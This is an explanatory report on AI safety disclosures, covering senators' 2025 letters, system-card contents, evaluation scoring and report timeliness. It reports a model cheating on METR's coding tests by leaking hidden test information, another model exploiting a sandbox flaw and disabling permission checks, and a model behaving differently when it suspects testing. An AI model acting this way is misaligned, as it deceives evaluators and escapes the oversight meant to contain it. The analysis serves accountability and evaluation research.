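# Safety disclosure at AI model release, and how outside evaluators depend on it

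## What did the senators ask AI companies to disclose?

Safety disclosure means that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes what it knows about a model's risks around the time it puts the model into use. A model is the program inside a product such as ChatGPT. The developer trains it on large amounts of text and other data, then adds instructions, filters and an interface around it. A release is the first time anyone outside the company can use the model. Companies often give a few selected customers access before the public, so one model can have two or three dates that journalists could fairly call its release.

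Around the time they release a model, most large developers publish a document describing it and the safety tests they ran on it. A model card covers the model itself, while a system card also covers the product it is used in and its safeguards, which are measures that limit harm, such as training to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and age checks. Developers use the two names loosely, and "safety report" can mean either.

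Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) for models that did one narrow job. Their examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a scorer of toxic comments. A card of a page or two would name the model's makers, its intended uses, the data behind it and its error rates for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide bad results for some groups. That format suits a model with few uses, but a general-purpose language model can debug code or comfort a distressed teenager, and its safety depends heavily on the instructions and filters around it. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card of about sixty pages for GPT-4 that described what outside experts had got the model to do before launch and how the launched version differed from an early one. Other developers followed with similar documents,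 some of which now exceed a hundred pages. Much of the added length covers tests of dangerous abilities. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that they defined in advance and at which stronger safeguards are due.

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. Some work under contract and get access before release, while others use the same product as everybody else. Both kinds get results that depend on details often known only to the developer. The checkpoint, or saved version of the model being tested, may differ from the version that customers get. Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. If an evaluator fails to get a model to do something dangerous, and does not know how hard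 the developer tried, it is difficult to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator lacked the skill to elicit it.

### The letters of December 2025

In December 2025, four US senators wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Luka and Character.AI, asking them to improve their safety disclosures. Brian Schatz (Democrat, Hawaii) and Katie Britt (Republican, Alabama) led the group, and James Lankford (Republican, Oklahoma) and Chris Coons (Democrat, Delaware) also signed.

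Unlike the other companies on that list, Luka and Character.AI are known for companionship rather than general-purpose assistants. Luka makes Replika, which Luka's chief executive described as an app for long-term relationships with a chatbot, possibly even "marriage", according to a news story that Senator Peter Welch's office reposted. Character.AI's users talk to invented characters. A document about the model alone would leave out much of what worries the senators about these products, because the persona and the age check are part of the app.

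The letters most likely went out on Thursday 11 December 2025. The press release from the Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), is dated Tuesday 16 December, and Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* also reports that she signed on Tuesday. But NBC News' exclusive, *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, reports that the senators sent the letters on Thursday. Quiver Quantitative's *Schatz and Britt Urge AI Companies for Timely Safety Disclosures* (2025) summarises Schatz's own release and estimates his wealth as of 12 December, so his office had probably published the release by that Friday. Thursday 4 December looks unlikely because NBC gave its story on these letters a higher serial number than *Senators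 demand answers from AI companies on how they're combating scammers*, its report on unrelated letters that Hassan and Hawley (2025) dated 11 December.

The senators wrote amid lawsuits and new bills. NBC News reports that families had partly blamed chatbots for teenagers' suicides, and that Character.AI had said in October it would bar under-18s from its open-ended chatbot. A Florida mother is suing the company over her son's death, and the company denies her allegations. Also in October, Britt and two other senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from AI chatbots, so she at least did not see disclosure as a substitute for regulating the products directly.

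Senators had sent similar letters before. In July 2024, Schatz, Luján and colleagues asked OpenAI what it had learned from measuring its models after deployment, and whether it would publish retrospective impact assessments of models already in use. In April 2025, Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch asked the companion-app companies Character.AI, Luka and Chai about their safety measures and any research on whether those measures worked. In the December letters, senators wrote to more of the industry and asked for commitments as well as information.

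### The senators' reasoning

The senators' letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appears in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*. The senators begin by citing reports of chatbots that engaged in suicidal fantasies with children, drafted suicide notes and gave specific instructions for self-harm. They add that even chatbots aimed at children, with additional safeguards, had produced violent and sexual content and material that encouraged eating disorders.

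The senators blame this on two failures: companies did not adequately test their models for the ways people might use them, and they did not adequately disclose risks they knew about. A duty to publish directly addresses the second failure but addresses the first only indirectly, and only if the format shows what a company didn't test. If a model card has no section on eating disorders, most readers can't easily tell whether the model is safe in that respect or the developer never checked.

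Robbie Torney (2025), of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had made the complaint more specifically in written answers to the Senate after a hearing that September. He wrote that most platforms publish model cards, but the cards rarely address risks specific to young people. He wanted false positive and false negative rates for content filters, for each category of harm and each age group. He also wanted the accuracy of age estimation and figures on how often users heed warnings and how often they get round them. Companies can't report that last figure on release day, because it comes from observing people using the product. If Torney is right about what families need, even a prompt and thorough system card would leave out part of it, and companies would have to keep reporting after release.

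The senators extend their concern about children to larger dangers, arguing that if companies struggle to predict and limit fairly well understood risks, there is reason to worry about more complex ones. This inference has some force where the same process handles both kinds of risk. A developer whose testing before launch misses how a model behaves in a long conversation about suicide may also miss other problems that only appear in long conversations. The inference is weaker where the processes differ. A company might spend heavily on testing whether its model helps with biological weapons and rather little on eating disorders, and a failure on eating disorders would then reflect its priorities more than its competence. Some failures with children may also come from commercial choices, such as designing an AI companion to keep people talking, and these would be weak evidence about whether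 the company can measure a dangerous capability.

The senators make fewer new requests about national security. They support the disclosures companies have made about how advanced models might help with misuse in cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also ask companies to keep the promises many made at the Seoul AI Summit or in support of the G7 Code of Conduct.

The senators then describe the safety reports, known as model and system cards, as the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". This seems a fair description of their purpose, but nutrition labels follow stricter rules and are easier to check. A US food label lists set quantities in a format that a regulator prescribes, and anyone can buy the food and have a laboratory test it. A model's developer largely picks its own tests and decides how to present the results. An outsider who buys access to the same model and gets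 a different result may simply have used different prompts.

The senators seem aware of the gap, because the defects they go on to name are mostly ways in which cards fall short of labels:

- Disclosure can be inconsistent or insufficient, and it can lack standardisation.
- The report may not come out alongside the product.
- Developers decide for themselves which releases are "major" and which "minor", sometimes without explanation.
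- Developers may not update a report while the public is still using the model, even when there is new information, including about safeguards.

The point about major and minor releases is the least obvious and perhaps the most consequential. A developer that promises a report with every major release can publish nothing for a new model without breaking its promise, if it calls the model an update. The senators also qualify all four complaints with "can", "may" or "sometimes", and they name no company and give no counts. A single late report would make the complaint about lateness true, but whether it describes the industry depends on how often reports are late and by how much.

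### The requests and the replies

The senators asked for answers by 8 January 2026. NBC News counts eleven commitments in the letters and describes three: to research the long-term psychological impact of chatbots, to disclose whether companies use chatbot data for targeted advertising, and to collaborate with external experts on safety evaluations. Both senators' offices also mention timely and consistent disclosures around model releases, which may cover several of the eleven. The copy of the letter in Schatz's press release omits the questions, so it does not show the other commitments. The known commitments go well beyond what model and system cards cover. For example, testing a model would not reveal whether a company uses chatbot data for advertising.

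Anthropic and Meta responded to the letter by pointing NBC to their transparency websites. Microsoft declined to comment, and Character.AI said that it was reviewing the letter and looked forward to engaging with the senators. Google, Luka, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately respond. Neither the companies nor the senators appear to have published any replies sent by the January deadline. The four senators wrote on their own account and could not compel an answer. In September 2026 they turned to legislation. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that under their bill the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies.

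### What in the claim can be tested

The senators write that companies must keep monitoring their models and disclose new developments because this information "enables third-party evaluators to assess a model's risks" and helps organisations, governments and consumers make better-informed decisions. They offer no evidence for this claim in the letter. It depends on several assumptions, and no single study could settle them all.

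Timeliness is the easiest to measure. The disclosure lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its safety report. The senators' standard is publication alongside the product, which means a lag of zero. Staged releases complicate the count because a report published on the day of the public launch may be weeks late for customers who used the preview.

The letter uses "consistency" in two senses. The first is coverage, or whether every release gets a report. Reports are easy to count, but the developer influences how many releases they are compared with, because it decides what to call a new release. Coverage therefore depends heavily on what counts as a substantial modification, a change to a released model large enough to call for new testing or a new report. Laws and companies define this differently. The second sense is comparability. If two companies each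 report that their model handles 99% of self-harm prompts safely, but each wrote its own prompts, a reader can't tell from those figures which model is safer.

Checking whether developers update their reports means comparing dated versions with what happened to the models. A report that was accurate when it came out can become misleading if the developer loosens a filter or an incident comes to light. An incident is an event, in testing or in use, in which a model caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits.

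Usefulness to evaluators is harder to define, because "enables" could mean that evaluators cannot work without the reports or only that the reports help. The first reading looks wrong, because anyone can test a public chatbot without a system card. An evaluator with an excellent card but no access to the model can check little beyond whether the developer's reasoning is coherent. A fairer test is whether evaluators use reports to do things they otherwise could not, such as repeating one of the developer's tests or spotting a risk that nobody tested for.

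Early evidence suggests that publishing more is not enough. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as the letters, a panel of experts credited xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai with sharing more about how they assess risk, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. The panel still found that key categories of risk were under-addressed and that the models' external reviewers were not truly independent. It also thought that companies had not adequately tested external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. This is one panel's judgement at one moment, and it cannot show how much worse outside evaluation would have been if the companies had published less.

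The senators' sentence mentions governments and consumers together, but they need different things. Evidence that a report was useful to a government would be an official acting differently because of it, such as by opening an investigation or declining to buy a product. For a report to be useful to consumers, they have to find it, understand it and have an alternative to choose. A hundred-page system card could be very useful to a regulator but useless to a parent whose fourteen-year-old has just installed a companion app.

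## What does a safety report contain, and what is left out?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, on 22 September 2026, with a system card dated the same day. Anthropic's safety reports are among the longest in the industry, so a fact missing from one of its cards was probably not left out for lack of space.

### The parts of a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 appears to follow the same structure as the card Anthropic published three weeks earlier for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic offers it to people and organisations it has vetted. The earlier card's contents list gives a rough idea of how many pages each subject gets. The table lists those page counts beside Anthropic's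 main findings for Opus 5.5.

| Part of the card | Pages in the Fable and Mythos card | Anthropic's main findings for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | It could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but falls short of the threshold for new ones. It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | It matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test. Anthropic sees no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. |
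| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | It is broadly comparable to Opus 5, but does worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. |
| Agentic safety | 13 | It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, with the extra safeguards of the finished product switched off. |
| Alignment | 49 | It has the best score so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. |
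| Capabilities | 40 | It improves on Opus 5 in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks. |

An "agentic" model acts through software, for example by running code or clicking through websites. "Alignment" refers to whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, including when nobody is checking.

The subjects that worried the senators most take up little of this space. In the Fable and Mythos card, child safety gets about two pages, suicide and self-harm about three, and disordered eating about one. Model welfare, which concerns whether the model might have experiences that matter, gets 27 pages. Page counts are a crude measure, because a good test can fit on one page, and the page on disordered eating at least shows that Anthropic checked. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic summarises its child safety and mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's. A parent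 can infer from this that the new model is probably no worse than the old one, but can't tell how often either fails.

Many of the headline findings compare the new model with an older one, so their value depends on an earlier judgement that the older model was safe enough. Small declines can also add up over several releases without any one of them looking serious. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances, and that its election integrity results were slightly lower but within the margin of error. Neither result is alarming, but to check for a trend, a reader would have to compare several system cards, and the comparison would be valid only if the tests had stayed the same.

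The alignment findings look better but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated situations and grades its conduct. The model tried to get round its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). But the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) adds that Anthropic found signs the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and Opus 5.5 recognises more tests than Opus 5 did, part of the 85% reduction would come from the testing conditions. To separate this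 effect from a real improvement, a reader would need to know how often each model recognised the tests, and preferably how each behaved in real use.

Outside testing gets less prominence. METR, a research non-profit, and a body called Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before release, and Anthropic writes that external testing gave findings "consistent with" its verdict on the model's ability to do AI research. Consistency is weak support, because a test can be consistent with the verdict even if it would have given the same result had the verdict been wrong. In the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations itself, but an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and included it in the card.

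### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers have to take the company's word at every step, from the definition of the threshold to the model's release.

The definitions come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic both writes these definitions and judges whether its models meet them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who reviews system cards, objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the CB-2 threshold had previously covered significant help to dangerous people in general.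 He argued that narrowing it to the replacement of scarce experts made it strictly harder to cross. He also pointed out that Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card.

The narrower definition makes sense if a shortage of experts is what stops people from making new weapons. But the new threshold might not cover a model that helps in some other way, such as by speeding up a competent team's existing work. Either way, "below CB-2" no longer means what it did under the old wording. Anthropic has since been more open about this. Under policy changes, the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an entry for an updated threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, which is probably the same change.

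The tests measure safer, related skills because nobody can responsibly run a trial in which people use a model to build a new weapon. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran two automated tests relevant to CB-2. In one, the model designs RNA sequences. In the other, it predicts whether altered versions of the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will still package their contents. A reader has to assume that skill at these tasks gives some indication of skill at dangerous ones.

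Anthropic then has to turn the scores into a verdict. It reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". It's unclear from this reasoning how many of those weaknesses the next model would have to overcome before Anthropic changed its verdict. The verdict on AI research is more precise. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. Outsiders can picture the measurement that would have reversed that conclusion, although only Anthropic has the data.

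Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the threshold verdict did not dictate that choice. In July it had released Opus 5 with lighter biological classifiers than Fable's, even though, as thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5*, both models fell on the same side of each threshold. (A classifier is a separate program that screens what users ask and what the model answers.) Anthropic said it did this because Opus 5 was weaker in practice, wasting effort on checking its own work and over-engineering its solutions. That may well be right, but it means that a reader who knows only which thresholds a model has crossed can't predict how well protected it will be.

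"The same safeguards" can also change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for medicine or weapons. A reader told that a September model has Fable 5's safeguards therefore needs to know whether these are the filters from before or after this change.

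Anthropic then released the model to the public, with a verification programme for research organisations whose biology work the filters obstruct. Whether that was reasonable depends largely on how well the filters hold up against someone determined to evade them. For cybersecurity, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that it would rate at the top of its own severity scale. How reassuring this is depends on who looked, for how long and with what skill.

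### What makes a result checkable

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests, but they can judge a result if the developer reports how it came about. They need to know:

- which checkpoint the testers used, and whether its safeguards were on. Anthropic states in the Fable and Mythos card that its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise.
- how the testers elicited the behaviour, including how much text the model could produce before it had to stop.
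- how many attempts the model had, and whether one success in ten counts as a pass.
- the scoring rule, including what testers did with runs that crashed or in which the model cheated.
- how well people do on the same task, and how skilled those people were.
- the uncertainty, usually as a range of true values that would fit the results.
- what result would have changed the decision. If the developer doesn't fix this beforehand, it can adapt its interpretation to whatever score comes out.

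McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) turns requirements of this kind into a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's performance, the baselines for comparison and the interpretation of the results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because reports often gave outsiders too little information to vouch for the quality of the tests. They intended it as a checklist for developers and a way for outsiders to grade existing reports, and they supplied sample answers as examples of exemplary reporting.

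A later paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM, so a missing item indicates that developers didn't think it worth reporting at the time, not that they refused a request for it.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria while describing a poor test. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. A company could follow it fully and still tell readers almost nothing about how it tested for self-harm or disordered eating, so STREAM would do little about the failures the senators raised at the start of their letter.

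Two tests from 2026 show how much can depend on the items in the list above that may look like technicalities. Outside evaluators ran both tests and reported their methods fairly fully.

### How the scoring rule changed a result

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR measures length by human working time, so a model with an 11-hour horizon has even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

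GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

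| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The intervals don't reflect this spread, because each is calculated under a single scoring rule. Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the true figure was very probably below 40 hours.

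There is a case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what useful work the model will do, since a customer who wants working software has little use for a program that only fools the tests. But it can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it did not do, although finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is also a skill, and a worrying one for cybersecurity. Discarding the runs avoids counting them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. All three rules depend on METR catching the cheating. Any that it missed counts as success even under the strictest rule, so 11.3 hours could still be too high.

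METR decided that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion seems reasonable, but readers of this independent evaluation still have to trust OpenAI's own numbers for part of the evidence.

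If OpenAI's system card had given only the 11.3-hour figure, that figure would have been correct under METR's usual rule. But it would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, as Transformer notes. Readers would not have been told that the test had largely stopped working.

### What three and six successes in ten can show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's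 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to show that the model's ability doubled in a month. An exact 95% interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. Its lower end is the success rate at which a model would match or beat the observed result only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a model would match or fall below it only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six in ten.

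The two ranges overlap a great deal, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the checkpoints directly. If the two were equally good and nine of the twenty runs were going to succeed whichever checkpoint made them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling them apart. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), so the cost of that many runs may be an obstacle.

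The results do show that both checkpoints can complete the attack at least sometimes. For a regulator worried about misuse, that may matter more than the exact success rate, because an attacker can try more than once. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never succeeded. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%, so this isn't decisive either. But both comparisons favor the newer checkpoint, and improvement seems more likely than not.

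Counting only completed attacks also leaves out partial progress. The first checkpoint finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the April test. The average number of steps can show a difference between two models even if both rarely or never complete the whole attack.

AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release. The evidence for a jump in this case is only suggestive, but whatever its size, readers can't tell whether a safety report's figures apply to the model they are using if the report doesn't name the checkpoint.

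AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. The simulated company had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. For those reasons, AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't settle that question. A reader who saw only "completed a full corporate network attack" might assume that the model could.

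### Reasons for withholding information

Developers have legitimate reasons for leaving some things out of their reports. But each reason applies only to certain facts, and developers can often publish part of the information they withhold.

The most persuasive reason to leave details out of a safety report is that they are hazardous. If Anthropic printed the questions in its weapons tests together with the model's best answers, it would be publishing the help that its safeguards exist to block. But the number of questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the width of the confidence interval would not help anyone make a pathogen. A developer could publish those along with a harmless sample question and keep the rest for vetted readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that several developers already share many details of their evaluations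 with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, although once a developer has fixed a weakness, it has less reason to hide how testers found it.

Companies can reasonably withhold details of how they trained a model to protect trade secrets. In the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, and a competitor would want to know the proportions. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details of testing. Elicitation methods can have some commercial value, since a technique that improves a model's performance in a test may also improve it in a product. But it's hard to see what a rival would gain from learning how many times a company ran a test or which checkpoint it used.

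Companies can also keep their plans confidential and still publish the analysis. For example, one of the models covered in Anthropic's August risk report appears in the contents list only as "Model 2".

Some tests stop working once they are public, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a published question may end up in the next model's training data along with its answer. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a mild example. Anthropic first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, then corrected this to say that the training mixture also included the public test questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores the ARC Foundation had reported on a semi-private set of puzzles, which Anthropic had not trained on.

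This is a good argument for keeping live test questions private, but not for withholding their number, format or difficulty. A developer could publish old questions once it had replaced them. A third party can also hold the questions, as the puzzle-setters did in this case, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer to keep the test uncontaminated. Anthropic is willing to publish the material for less sensitive tests, and the Fable and Mythos card has an appendix with the questions from its model welfare interviews.

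Avoiding embarrassment doesn't justify withholding a result, and no company claims that it does. Anthropic publishes many unflattering results. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and that, in very rare cases, the model launched helper programs with permission checks disabled. These admissions count in the company's favour, but readers can't tell whether it left out something worse. For example, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report", which would be true however many others it had run and left out. There is no evidence that it left any out. A complete list of tests, with a reason for each withheld result, would remove the doubt, especially if the developer set the list before testing.

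A developer can give any of the legitimate reasons for a redaction when the real one is to avoid embarrassment, because outsiders can't tell whether the removed text was hazardous or embarrassing. Marked redactions help a little. If the developer marks each gap and gives the type of reason for it, readers can ask about text they otherwise wouldn't know was missing. Anthropic published its August risk report in redacted form, and the contents list includes a section on the scope of the redactions. But marking a redaction doesn't prove that the stated reason is genuine. Someone with no stake in the company's reputation has to read the full text and be free to say publicly if a redaction was unjustified.

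In exchange for access to non-public information about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve its post. METR writes that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI also let METR publish that the model had cheated at a record rate, which suggests good faith. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

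### Whether longer reports are more informative

The Fable and Mythos card is over 200 pages long. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 was 244 pages, as thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, and it came out only six weeks after the previous model. OpenAI's cards are shorter, and in *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's.

Longer cards give a developer room to cover subjects it would leave out of a short one. Most of the unflattering findings about Mythos 5.1, for example, are details that would be easy to cut. Longer cards also give critics more material, and thezvi's sharpest objections to Anthropic draw on what the company itself published.

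However, the extra pages don't necessarily explain the most important decisions. In his review of Opus 5, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes". Several months earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had noted that Anthropic could not use its normal methods to rule out that the model had reached a higher threshold for AI research, and had released it on the basis of a survey of its own staff. He thought the release was justified and that other companies' systems were worse. Such judgements may be unavoidable when tests are no longer informative, but adding pages on other subjects does not make them easier to check.

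Small changes are also easy to miss in a long document. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records a correction made four days after its first entry. The correction changed the wording of a commitment from "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the new wording matches its original promise. The added word narrows which models the promise covers, and few readers would have noticed it without the changelog.

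In a post of about a thousand words on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explains which versions of the model it had, how it defined cheating, how each scoring rule affects the result, how uncertain the estimates are and why it trusts none of them. The post contains enough information for a reader to dispute METR's conclusion without other sources. By comparison, about a fifth of the Fable and Mythos card consists of capability results in areas such as coding and office work. Some of these bear on risk, but they also help to sell the model. Anthropic could probably help outside evaluators more with a single page on each major verdict, listing the tests behind it and the results that would have reversed it.

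## Are the reports on time, and does every release get one?

Six of the eight companies that received the senators' letters had already promised to report publicly on their models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta made that promise at the White House in 2023 and again, together with xAI, at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The other two, Character.AI and Luka, were not among the original signatories of either set of commitments. None of the promises had a deadline, so the senators' request for reports alongside the product went beyond what the companies had agreed to.

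### What companies had promised

In July 2023, seven companies accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The document doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline for the reports.

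The commitment to adversarial testing is an indirect argument for publishing reports on time. The testing is meant to show whether a model is fit for deployment, so a company has to do it before deployment. A company that kept this commitment would have most of the material for its report ready on release day, and a long delay would more likely come from writing, legal review or a decision to wait than from unfinished tests.

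It is harder to tell which models the commitments cover. The July commitments apply to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every general-purpose model that a large developer releases today. If it means the time of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than all its rivals. Eight more companies joined in September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one. That wording covers a weaker developer's new flagship, but not a cheaper model that any developer releases after its flagship, however many people use it.

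Within a month, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies asking them to extend the commitments to their less capable models (Warner, 2023). He thought these models could produce the most frequent examples of misuse because more people adopt them. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists principles for release decisions among the commitments' notable omissions. A company could therefore report bad results and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to report.

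The G7 countries used similar language in October 2023. Their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" and says developers should keep the reports up to date. It doesn't limit reporting to systems that outperform older ones, but it also doesn't define "significant." The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a voluntary survey to monitor how developers apply the code. The survey covers a company's general practices, so it won't show whether a particular model got a report.

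In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of their models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is covered. But companies may withhold information about how they carry out the commitments if publishing it would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information, to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company is the only party the text names to make that judgment. Companies should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A company that briefed its government before a launch and the public much later would not clearly have broken any of these terms.

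### How to count late and missing reports

Disclosure lag is the number of days from a model's release to its report, and it is negative if the report appears first. Coverage is the share of releases that have a report.

Average lag leaves out releases that never get a report, and coverage, the share of releases that ever get one, ignores how late the reports are, so neither figure means much alone. Suppose a developer makes ten releases. It reports on six of them the same day, on two 40 days later, and on two never. Its coverage is 80% and its average lag is 10 days, but only 60% of its releases had a report on release day. If the developer had skipped the two late reports, its average lag would have fallen to zero. A better measure is the share of releases that have a report by a fixed point, such as release day or 30 days later.

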